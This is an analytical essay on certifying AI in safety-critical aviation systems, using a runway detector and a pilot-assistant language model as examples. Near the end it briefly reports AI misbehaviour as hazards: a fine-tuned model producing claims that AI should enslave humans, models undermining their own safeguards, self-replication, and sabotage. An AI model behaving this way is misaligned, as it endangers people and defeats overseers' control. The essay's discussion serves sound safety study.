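# Safe AI or safe use of AI: what can be certified in safety-critical systems

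## What safety and certification mean for a system that contains AI

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or misuse can kill or injure people or seriously damage the environment. Examples include airliners, nuclear power plants and railway signals. A regulator usually has to approve such a system before anyone may operate it. Engineers now want to put artificial intelligence (AI) in these systems, often in the form of a neural network. A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Siff (2026) reported in *AI Comes to the Cockpit* that more than a dozen companies were working on cockpit products that involve AI.

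The question is which of two claims can be certified: that the AI itself is safe, whatever system it goes into, or that a whole system is acceptably safe when it uses the AI for a stated purpose within stated limits. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, call these "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and worry that research concentrates on safe AI when many systems need only safe use. The choice matters most for general-purpose AI, meaning a model or system that can do many tasks and wasn't built for one stated use.

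### Hazard, risk, safety and reliability

A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, such as a fire in an aircraft's cargo hold. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Safety means that the risk is acceptably low, though never zero. Reliability is a narrower concept, the probability that a component does what its specification requires for a given time or number of demands. Engineers can measure a part's reliability on a test bench, but they have to judge safety for the whole system in the environment where it operates.

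A perfectly reliable part can still be unsafe. An autopilot that holds the selected altitude without fail will fly the aircraft into a higher mountain in its path. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes the broader class of accidents, in which disoriented pilots fly "a perfectly good aircraft into the ground". Such accidents once accounted for half of all aviation deaths. An improved ground-proximity warning system largely ended them by adding a function the aircraft had lacked, without making the autopilot, the engines or any other existing part more reliable.

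A system can also be safe when one of its parts is unreliable. Winther and Fredriksen imagine an AI that controls an industrial process, with a separate, conventional safety function that shuts the process down when it nears a dangerous state, much as a reactor trip system does in a nuclear plant. If the AI behaves erratically, the plant shuts down too often and the owner loses production, but nobody is harmed. Winther and Fredriksen therefore class AI in this position as a reliability problem. Their conclusion depends on the safety function being independent of the AI and on the system having a safe state to fall back on, which is simpler to provide for a train, which can stop at a red signal, than for an airliner on approach.

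### How civil aviation approves an aircraft

Certification is meant to assure the public that a system in service will not pose an unacceptable risk of harm. The applicant, normally the manufacturer, makes claims about safety and supplies evidence for them, and the regulator examines both. For aircraft, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union, and their rules for large aircraft are mostly the same. As Rushby explains, regulators approve software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, so established practice already leans towards certifying safe use.

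The process starts from the intended function, which is what the applicant tells the regulator the equipment is for. The US rule, as amended by the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires each item of equipment to be "of a kind and design appropriate to its intended function". Equipment that matters to safety must also perform as intended in the aircraft's operating conditions, whereas a passenger entertainment system only has to avoid compromising the safety of the aircraft and its other equipment.

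Engineers then ask what would happen if each function stopped, went wrong, or acted when it shouldn't. Rushby notes that a function that goes wrong is often more dangerous than one that merely stops. Each bad outcome is a failure condition. Engineers repeat the analysis because every remedy can fail in new ways. For example, an automatic extinguisher deals with fire in the cargo hold, but engineers must then consider what happens if it fails to go off, or goes off when there is no fire.

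The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance on this part of the rule, sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity and sets a limit on how often each may occur.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
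| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years. The billion-hour figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Analysing every hazard against that total proved impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

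The limit thus applies to each failure condition separately, and the figure of one hundred was assumed rather than counted. The FAA states that its values are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The rule also bars any catastrophic condition that results from a single failure. This second requirement is older than the number and arguably contributes more to safety, because designers must provide backups even for parts they believe will never break.

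### Why software needs more than tests

When physical parts fail independently, engineers can multiply their failure probabilities to find the much smaller probability that they fail together. If two independent pumps each fail about once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten billion. Engineers can support this figure without running a test for ten billion hours.

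The calculation does not work for two copies of the same program. Software fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code, not because it wears out, and both copies contain the same mistakes. Developers cannot rely on testing to find them all. According to the FAA's guidance, exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can determine all its states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests.

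Regulators therefore accept another kind of evidence, which the FAA calls development assurance. This is planned, systematic work to find and correct mistakes throughout development. The main guidance for software is DO-178C. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* describes it as a set of objectives for the development process, activities that satisfy them and descriptions of the evidence. The number of objectives that apply depends on how much harm the software could do. Levels range from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. *DO-178C Guidance*, from the testing-tool vendor Rapita Systems, lists 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), an applicant who follows DO-178C should satisfy every objective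 for the assigned level and keep records that demonstrate this.

Much of this work concerns traceability. For example, one requirement might be that the aircraft must warn the crew if it descends below a certain height with the landing gear up. Developers refine this into a software requirement, a detailed design that compares the aircraft's height with the limit, and then a few lines of code, and they write tests for each stage. A reviewer can trace the requirement to its code and tests, and trace any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it.

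At Level A, the tests must also make every decision in the code, and every condition within a decision, take each possible outcome. Rushby identifies three purposes for this rule. It makes testing thorough. It also forces developers to write requirements about as detailed as the code, because they must derive the tests from the requirements but measure them against the code. Finally, it exposes code that no requirement calls for, which might otherwise do something unexpected in flight.

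All this evidence concerns correctness, whereas the limits in the table concern rates of failure. It is unclear why meeting five more objectives, or fifty, should make a catastrophe less frequent by some factor. Rushby calls this a conundrum and says that it has received scant attention. Still, the method does seem to work. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 complicate that record, because flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, as its requirements specified. Rushby also credits circumstances outside the guidance, including careful accident investigation, a few experienced manufacturers, and designs that change in steps ten or twenty years apart. AI developers have no comparable history, and their designs change much faster.

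### Why a trained network fits badly

A neural network is developed differently. Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024) describe the usual steps in *Towards certifiable AI in aviation*. Developers collect examples, divide them into sets for training, validation and testing, and choose the number and type of the network's layers. In training, an algorithm runs the examples through the network in batches, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error. After each full pass, the developers try the network on the validation set to see whether it has learned something general or only memorised the examples. They stop when its score on the test set is good enough. Bello and colleagues observe that this cycle usually includes no formal qualification steps.

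Conventional assurance needs what Goodloe, in the NASA paper *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, calls an actionable specification, one precise enough to settle what counts as wrong behaviour. If ψ describes the starting conditions and φ the required result, a program is correct when every run that starts with ψ true finishes with φ true. Engineers can write φ for a fuel management system. For a network that sorts photographs of birds, they have many gigabytes of examples, but nobody writes down how to recognise each bird. Goodloe says that "the data is the algorithm" and asks what would constitute a specification of a hummingbird.

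Requirements can be traced as far as the data, but not to the weights. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how a high-level requirement can lead to requirements on performance and on data, with the data set standing in for the detailed design. Optimisation then produces the weights from the data, and nobody can tell which weights implement a given requirement or which requirement a given weight serves. Coverage also loses its meaning. Tests that activate every neuron are easy to devise, but Goodloe finds them uninformative because a network contains little of the branching that coverage measures in ordinary code.

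*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier report on neural networks in aviation, which describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". The 2026 paper ties the problem to systems that can give different outputs for the same input. That seems only partly right, because a network with fixed weights can return the same answer to the same image every time. Many language models do vary, because the software around them picks words partly at random. But even perfect repeatability would not close the gap between requirements and implementation, because the result for one image does not show what the result will be for a slightly different one. Luettig and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a network recognise an object with 98% probability. Tests can confirm the figure on the chosen images, but safety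 then depends on the other 2% and on images unlike any in the set.

Some properties of a network can be stated exactly. The best known is local robustness, which requires a network N to give N(x) = N(x₀) for every input x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, so that changing x₀ by at most δ never changes the label. Automated tools can check this, at least on small networks, but a network also passes the check if it gives x₀ and every input within δ of it the same wrong label.

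The difficulty varies with the task. Engineers already know how to build an aircraft collision-avoidance system by conventional means, so they have a specification for checking a network that takes over the job. Goodloe recommends starting with such functions. Perception has no such specification yet, and the rules are still being developed. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA was moving toward domain-specific requirements for AI in September.

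### A runway detector and a crew assistant

Two cockpit functions will serve as running examples. The first is a runway detector, which helps the crew check the aircraft's alignment during the approach to landing. A camera films the view ahead, and a neural network marks the runway in each image or reports that there is none. Developers already have image collections for this task, such as LARD and its successor LARD 2.0, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites.

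The crew assistant is a language model, a network that produces text in reply to text. Pilots ask it questions in ordinary words, for example about a procedure, the weather at another airport or the meaning of a warning. A similar assistant may be available before long. Airbus signed an agreement with the French company Mistral AI in May 2026, and Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* lists pilot assistance among the intended applications.

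The runway detector is a bounded system, with one kind of input, one kind of output, one phase of flight and an intended function that can be stated in a single sentence. The crew assistant is open-ended, because pilots can ask it anything and it can reply with anything.

This difference appears when an applicant tries to list the failure conditions. The FAA points out in its guidance that a system may be complex inside and still fail in only a few ways. Its example is a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The potential failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. Similarly, the runway detector can miss the runway, mark it in the wrong place, or mark a taxiway instead. An engineer can assign a severity to each of these failures.

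For the crew assistant, "misleading information" covers wrong answers about both the catering and the distance needed to stop on a wet runway. The severity depends on the question, and the applicant does not know the questions in advance. The applicant could assume the worst case and hold the entire language model to Level A. The applicant could also narrow the intended function, for example to finding and displaying the relevant page of the approved manual, and classify the failures of that function.

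## The argument that safety belongs to a use and not to a model

An applicant who narrows the crew assistant's intended function gives up some of what makes the assistant attractive. Many safety engineers think that nobody can show a general-purpose model is safe apart from a particular use, and that the applicant therefore has no choice. Their argument has the following steps.

1. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people or the environment.
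2. Whether a model's output leads to harm depends on the system around the model and on the setting.
3. To judge whether the risk is acceptable, an assessor therefore needs a stated use and the hazards that arise in it.
4. A general-purpose model has no stated use, and its possible uses are too many for anyone to list their hazards.
5. No available method gets round this by reliably preventing unsafe outputs in every use.

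Conclusion: nobody can show that a general-purpose model is safe as such. An applicant can show safety only for a stated use.

The argument has three versions because authors rely on different premises. The conceptual version rests on premises 1 and 2. If harm always depends on the surrounding system, then calling a model "safe" is ill-formed, rather like calling a single word true outside any sentence. The practical version rests on premise 4. On this version, "safe model" could mean "safe in every use", but nobody could finish the analysis. The empirical version rests on premise 5 and concerns the methods engineers have today. A better training method could refute the empirical version without affecting the conceptual one.

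### Why good behaviour in a component is not enough

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The context of use includes other software, the hardware, the physical surroundings, the people who act on the output and the institution, for instance a hospital that relies on the technology because it is short of staff. Habli adds that acceptability depends on who bears the risk and what the alternatives are, which measurements of a model cannot establish.

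A definition can't prove much by itself, since an opponent can choose another one. Accidents give Premise 2 better support. In *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson describes an F-16 fighter whose computer raised the landing gear at a test pilot's command while the aircraft stood on the runway. The software requirements hadn't included a check for weight on the wheels. In another case, the FAA warned that an aircraft's stall warning could come late if the stall began while the flaps were moving. Each component met its specification, and the delay came from their interaction. Leveson traces almost all software-related accidents in the two decades before the paper to flawed requirements, such as wrong assumptions about the controlled system or conditions that nobody had provided for.

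The Ariane rockets are probably the clearest case, because the same software was used in a different system. The inertial reference software worked well in Ariane 4, and engineers reused it in Ariane 5. On the new rocket's first flight, in 1996, its higher horizontal speed produced a number too large for the software to convert, and the flight ended in an explosion.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies this tradition to general-purpose AI. It responds to the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts, which defines the safety of an AI system as the property of avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that this definition describes reliability rather than safety, and points out that a face recognition system becomes more dangerous as it gets more accurate if its owner wants to persecute a minority.

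A language model's surroundings affect its behaviour as well as the consequences of that behaviour. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists prompts, retrieved documents, connected tools and users' working habits among the influences. The same model may answer a question about a warning light correctly with the aircraft manual attached and wrongly without it, so even the crew assistant's reliability depends on more than the model.

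Premise 2 therefore looks sound, but it is less specific than its supporters need, since it applies to a runway detector, an altimeter or a steel bolt as much as to a general-purpose model. Dobbe moves from the claim that models "cannot be safe in isolation" to the heading "'Safe General-Purpose AI' is an oxymoron", which does not follow. An oxymoron is a contradiction in terms, but when Dobbe asks whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe, the answer is "In some ways, yes", because generality brings complexity and complexity brings more sources of hazard. That is a matter of degree, so it belongs to the practical version of the argument. Dobbe also gives practical advice, which is to build a simpler model in many safety-critical settings.

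### Whether "safe model" means anything

The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2025), in *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"*, compares AI with a laptop. People can use laptops well or irresponsibly, but Ng considers "laptop safety" an obviously flawed notion, because only the use is safe or unsafe. Ng concedes that an aeroplane can itself be unsafe, since the way it is built can create a high chance of mishap even with a skilled and attentive pilot. The argument therefore depends on whether a model is more like a laptop or an aeroplane, and Ng offers little support for the laptop comparison. The laptop is also a doubtful example, because manufacturers have recalled laptops whose batteries could catch fire regardless of what the laptop was being used for.

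The essay *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes an image classifier that can output only "hot dog" or "not hot dog", however clever the model inside it is. This is a good example of safety by design, and it shows that an engineer can sometimes make the model's own properties irrelevant to safety. But such a restriction would be pointless unless some models were more dangerous than others without it.

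*Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (Manheim, 2023) starts from how engineers verify a system, which is by comparing it with a requirement that it could fail. A metal rod, for example, is rated for a certain load, for a certain time, within a range of temperatures, and a test shows whether it stays within those limits. Language models had no list of what they must and must not do, so Manheim concluded that developers who called them safe were not making a meaningful claim.

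One reader of the post objected that a rod that meets a standard would be exactly as strong if nobody had written the standard. Another observed that people can talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is safe, even though there is no safety standard for grizzly bears. The same reader added that nearly everyone would call a system unsafe if it killed 99% of life on Earth, without needing further specification.

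Manheim replied that the title should perhaps have been about what people can reasonably claim. The revised claim is that nobody can say a system is safe in a specific way without an idea of what being unsafe in that way would mean. This is much easier to defend, but it is no longer a conceptual claim, because it allows a developer who names the specific ways to make a meaningful claim about a model. The revised claim is still enough for certification, since a regulator is interested in what an applicant can show.

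One sympathetic reader went further than Manheim and wrote that only applications can be unsafe, leaving aside "exotic concerns" about models that pursue their own aims. The same reader praised tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, and thought they showed that GPT-4 was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways inside any system that was not already dangerous. If so, ARC had established something about the model's safety across a great many uses, which is impossible according to the conceptual version of the argument.

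*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes a stronger argument, because it concerns information rather than the meaning of a word. A criminal might ask a language model for an email telling an employee to open a link before a deadline. The email itself is harmless. The harm is in the linked page, which the model never receives. A developer could prevent such phishing emails only by training the model to refuse to write any emails. Better training would not help the model tell harmful requests from innocent ones, because the input lacks the information that distinguishes them.

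Narayanan and Kapoor say their claim mainly concerns misuse and applies "less strongly" to accidents. They also make exceptions for output that is bad however it is used, such as sexual images of children. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its setting. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, since they do not call training models useless and their claim is mostly about where an assessor can judge the result, rather than where to put a safeguard.

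Much of this dispute is therefore about what "safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) found no consensus on which research topics the term "AI safety" covers. Suppose one engineer takes safety to mean avoiding harmful outputs and another takes it to mean freedom from unacceptable risk in use. They could agree on every fact about the crew assistant, including how often it errs and how the pilots respond, and still disagree about whether the model is safe.

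### *The Conscience Fallacy* and the dispute in 2026

The most recent form of the argument is directed at AI developers' safety frameworks, in which a company sets capability thresholds for its models and promises safeguards for any model that crosses one. California now requires large developers to publish these frameworks. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that they make the model secure but do not establish whether the system is safe.

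Singhal distinguishes safety from security in three ways. Safety is relative to the risk that society will tolerate, while security is relative to a policy that its owner writes. Safety covers the whole system, including people and their foreseeable misuse, but security often covers only a boundary around one component. Safety work can finish once the remaining risk is tolerable, whereas security work never finishes because adversaries adapt. For example, a gun is secure in a cabinet that only its owner can open, but keeping people safe from guns requires laws, training and norms that govern the owners.

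*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) draws the usual distinction, in which safety covers unintentional failures and security covers deliberate attacks. A model that undermines its own safeguards fits neither category well, because there may be no human attacker and the behavior isn't an ordinary malfunction. This may be one reason the terms keep shifting.

The fallacy that Singhal's title refers to is the belief that a system is safe because developers have installed a conscience in its most visible component. Singhal uses "conscience" to mean a model's trained judgement about which requests to refuse. Training shapes this judgement in advance, and the model can apply it only to what reaches its context, so it cannot establish the user's unstated purpose or what other software will do with the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email is an example of this limit.

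Singhal considers the objection that the frameworks already assess how companies deploy their models and what risk remains. Singhal replies that the developer chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient. This is a serious complaint. In aviation the regulator sets the limit of one in a billion, and the manufacturer has to meet it. But the complaint is about who decides, so it gives no particular support to certifying uses instead of models. An independent authority could set thresholds for models too, and a manufacturer could judge its own work on a narrowly defined use.

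Singhal also accepts that safeguards in the model are necessary, and writes that the claim "concerns definition rather than effectiveness", so an airline cannot use it to determine how much the safeguards reduce harm.

### Hazards that come with the model

One of Singhal's observations is an argument against a purely use-based approach. In most institutions several people handle an important decision, and one can catch another's mistake. A model merges much of this judgement into one set of weights, so a flaw in its training reaches every deployment at once unless something downstream catches it. Reliability engineers call this a common-mode failure, and it is also why two copies of a program do not back each other up.

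Such flaws can be far removed from an applicant's intended use. Singhal cites an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on a narrow set of insecure computer code. The resulting model's output contained malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claims that AI should enslave humans. An engineer who starts from the crew assistant's intended function, such as retrieving pages from a manual, would be unlikely to think of examining the code it was trained on.

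Deliberate misuse is another hazard that stays with a model across uses. A model that can help someone plan an attack still has that ability when an airline installs it as a documentation tool. The airline can restrict access and filter requests, but it will not see the need unless it knows about the ability.

A model might also act on its own initiative. OpenAI's framework, as Singhal reports, covers a model that copies and sustains itself, whether or not anyone told it to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has argued that testing just before release is too late, because some risks arise while the developer is building the model and using it internally. At that stage nobody has stated a use that a regulator could examine. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, likewise criticises many policy proposals for failing to confront the realities of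 creating powerful AI safely.

These cases are a problem for premise 3, which makes a stated use the starting point of every assessment. They weaken premise 2 less, because the severity still depends on the system. A model with a tendency to sabotage that is connected only to a display can mislead the pilots, but it cannot move the rudder. In such a case, the model's access matters more than its official purpose.

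*AI Safety* (2026) takes a middle position that fits this evidence better than either slogan. It separates failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight through which the model acts, and proposes safeguards for both. An applicant would then list, for each use, both the hazards that come with the model and those specific to that use.

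### Too many uses to list

The practical version of the argument starts from what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Materials limit how complicated a mechanical device can become, but software has no such limit, and a complicated design is at least as easy to write as a simple one. Developers can add features without any clear sign that they have passed the point where anyone can check the result. Leveson's model of the collision-avoidance logic in TCAS II, a system that nearly all US airliners carry, has about 10⁴⁰ states. A computer that had tested a billion states per second since the beginning of the universe would have covered less than one ten-trillionth of them.

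Regulators nevertheless approved TCAS II, so an enormous number of states does not rule out certification. The system has one intended function, and engineers can say what it should do when two aircraft converge. Dobbe quotes Leveson's earlier remark that software causes the worst trouble when no one knows what it is supposed to do, "or even what it should not do". General-purpose models have both a huge number of states and this lack of requirements, which is why Dobbe calls generative AI the epitome of the curse. The problem is made worse because one company trains a model and others build products on it, so the people who understand the cockpit and the people who made the model work for different companies.

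Habli describes the same difficulty from the analyst's side. For a narrow system, an engineer can name a hazard, such as misreading a "slow down" sign in fog, and estimate its risk, which Habli calls feasible though challenging. But developers of general-purpose models often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose. Even when a buyer specifies one, they usually lack the access to the model and its training data needed to estimate how likely a harmful output is. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a 2026 paper on policing, argues that users of narrow AI could calculate its accuracy against a task fixed in advance, but that open-ended answers have no settled standard of correctness.

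*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) applies this argument to certification. It calls the evaluation of general models "intractable" without a defined operating envelope, because the possible applications and risks are so numerous, and asks for a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The precedent is aviation, where a regulator issues a type certificate for a particular aircraft design under specific airworthiness requirements and has no standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf sees this as an advantage for applicants, since nobody has to work out how to evaluate a model for every conceivable task before approving it for one.

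Khlaaf also explains why training a model to follow human intentions, which researchers call alignment, would not replace the list of hazards. A self-driving car, for example, is required to move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The car could carry out its maker's intention perfectly and still cause a crash on the way. Engineers find the safety requirement by analysing the road and the other people on it.

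Regulators also issue type certificates for engines, separately from the aircraft that will carry them, so the aviation precedent supports the argument slightly less clearly than Khlaaf suggests. An even simpler example is a class 8.8 steel bolt, which has a nominal tensile strength of 800 megapascals and begins to stretch permanently at 80% of that. Its manufacturer does not know whether the buyer is building a crane or a shed, and does not need to list the possible uses.

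The designer can compare the bolt's rating with the load, but the rating does not make the bolt safe. The comparison works because a few numbers describe nearly everything about a bolt that matters to the designer, and because steel responds to a given force in the same way in a crane and a shed. Aircraft engines are far more complicated, but their certificates also include ratings and operating limits, and the aircraft manufacturer must still show that the installation is safe.

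So the practical version depends on whether a general-purpose model has properties that carry over in this way. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it does. A few tests can show that a car is safe to drive, because it will behave similarly in many other situations. The same cannot be assumed of AI models, and a few large deviations may be enough to change whether a model is judged safe. An airline that measures a model's error rate on questions about weather reports learns little about its error rate on questions about engine fires, even apart from the statistical limits of testing.

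This argument does not rule out certifying a model on its own. If researchers found a few measurements that predicted a model's behaviour across settings, regulators could rate models much as they rate engines. Local robustness is a modest start on such measurements for the runway detector, but nothing comparable seems to exist yet for the crew assistant.

### Whether any method prevents unsafe outputs

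For the empirical version, Dobbe relies on the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. The report found progress in training but no method that reliably prevented even overtly unsafe outputs. It also found none of the quantitative guarantees that other safety-critical fields have. These findings would no longer hold if someone invented a better method.

*Controllable AI* (2026) describes some candidates, including an estimator that certifies, at a stated confidence level, what a user can and cannot make a model do. Unlike a score on fixed test questions, such a certificate does not depend on which prompts people happen to send, and it includes the conditions under which it can fail. So far these guarantees cover a single feature, layer or dimension of behaviour, and the paper presents extending them to a full system as future work.

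*Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) argues that certification faces a permanent barrier. Its theorem states that no admissible method can uniformly certify a property that depends on everything a program does and that no finite local inspection of the program's structure can reveal. The paper counts the absence of deception and the refusal of harmful tasks among these properties, but leaves specialists to work out what the theorem means for existing safety methods.

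The word "uniformly" matters because a theorem about methods that must work for all models would leave room for a proof about one model, particularly one that its developers had designed to make such a proof possible. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of this kind, but they still prove individual programs correct.

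Premise 5 is also in tension with premise 2. If the setting determines whether an output is unsafe, a developer can train a model to avoid only those outputs that are recognisably unsafe in any setting, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. That training would not cover a stopping distance that is 300 metres too short, because it looks like any other number. Avoiding every overtly unsafe output would be valuable, but the crew assistant could still make its most dangerous errors.

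### The version that certification needs

Certification needs the practical version, together with the modest claim that severity depends on use. Suppose a developer proved that the crew assistant's model answers at most one in 10,000 questions wrongly, on any subject. That would be more than good enough for questions about catering. But suppose crews ask it for a stopping distance once per flight hour and act on the answer without checking. If a wrong answer counts as a hazardous failure condition, the limit is about one in ten million per flight hour, and the proved rate is 1,000 times too high. If a wrong answer counts as catastrophic, the rate is 100,000 times too high. The regulator therefore cannot judge whether the proved rate is acceptable without knowing the use.

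The example still allows a model to be called "safe". The developer has proved a property of the model, and the applicant can include it in the file, as an aircraft manufacturer does with an engine's ratings. The argument also applies to very reliable models. An error rate of one in ten billion would satisfy even the catastrophic limit at one question per hour, but the applicant would still have to tell the regulator how often crews ask questions and what they do with the answers.

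Approving a use can still require evidence about the model. Winther and Fredriksen, who favour safe use, say that the applicant needs evidence about the AI specifically when the AI is itself a key safety element. If the crew relies on the runway detector with no independent check, the applicant needs evidence about the network itself. If another instrument catches the detector's errors in time, most of the evidence has to cover that instrument and its independence from the detector.

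The use described in the approval documents must also match what the system lets people do. An applicant can write that the crew assistant only finds pages in the manual, but if the model will still answer any question, a tired pilot will sooner or later ask it whether the runway is long enough.

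## What testing can show when the pattern of use is unknown

If a pilot asks the crew assistant about stopping distances when it is approved only for finding pages in the manual, the mix of questions it receives changes. Engineers call this mix the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions a system will meet in use. A failure rate depends on the profile as well as on the system, which limits what an applicant can learn from even a very large test.

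### A failure rate belongs to a pattern of use

A demand is one occasion on which a system has to act, such as one question or one image. Let P(x) be the probability that a demand brings input x, and let f(x) be the chance that the system fails on x. The probability of failure on a random demand is then a sum over all possible inputs:

p = Σ P(x) · f(x)

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines a trained network's failure probability this way. If the network always gives the same answer to the same input, f(x) is either 0 or 1, and only the choice of inputs is random. If its answers to the same input vary, as with many language models, f(x) can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

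Without P, an assessor cannot certify a single failure rate. They could say only that the rate lies between the system's chance of failure on its easiest input and its chance on its hardest, which for a general-purpose model is close to saying "between 0 and 1". Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made the same point about ordinary programs. A program's reliability depends on the environment it is used in, so the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

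Suppose that a system fails once in a million demands under profile P. A customer then puts it to a new use, in which 1% of demands fall in a region where the system fails once in a hundred. The other 99% fail as rarely as before. The new rate is

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻⁴

or about one in ten thousand. The rate has risen a hundredfold and nobody has touched the model. The original testers could easily have missed the problem. Under P, the region can't have made up more than one demand in ten thousand, because otherwise its failures alone would have pushed the rate above one in a million. In a million test demands, the testers would have expected at most a hundred visits to the region and one failure there.

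If the profile moves only so far, the failure rate can rise only so far. Let Q be the new profile, and suppose that no input is more than k times as likely under Q as under P. Then Q(x) ≤ k · P(x) for every x, so

Σ Q(x) · f(x) ≤ k · Σ P(x) · f(x) = k · p

and the failure rate rises at most k-fold. An applicant could use this for the runway detector. Say that 10% of the test images show approaches at dusk, and that an airline flies 30% of its approaches at dusk. If the images are otherwise alike, k is 3, and the applicant can cover the change by demonstrating a rate three times lower than the target. If the test set contains no snow, however, there is no finite k for an airport in winter.

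A general-purpose model has no known k, because nobody has written down P and customers choose Q after the model is released. One remedy is to state the operating conditions in advance, as an operational design domain does. Another is to measure failure rates situation by situation, as *CUBICS* (2026) does for autonomous driving. An assessor could then reweight the results for a new route instead of testing from scratch. But somebody has to list the situations first, and the mix of inputs within each one has to stay roughly the same. There is no obvious way to make such a list for the questions pilots might ask.

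### How long a failure-free test has to run

Even an applicant who knows the profile exactly needs a long test to show that the failure rate is low. If failures occur at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This probability is 5% when λT = ln 20, which is about 3. After T hours without a failure, engineers can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 3/T on the failure rate, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

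Applied to the limits for aircraft failure conditions, it gives the following test times.

| Class | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 aircraft flying without pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342 years |

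These are minimum test times. A single failure raises the time needed at the catastrophic level to about 4.7 billion hours, and if the developers repair the fault, they must test the result as a new program.

The argument became well known through two 1993 papers, the one by Littlewood and Strigini and another by Butler and Finelli at NASA. The NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

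Butler and Finelli also examined whether developers could shorten the wait by extrapolating from the faults they repair. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority result. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would allow. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs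 are hard for everybody. Language models from different companies probably have the same problem, since developers train them on much of the same text.

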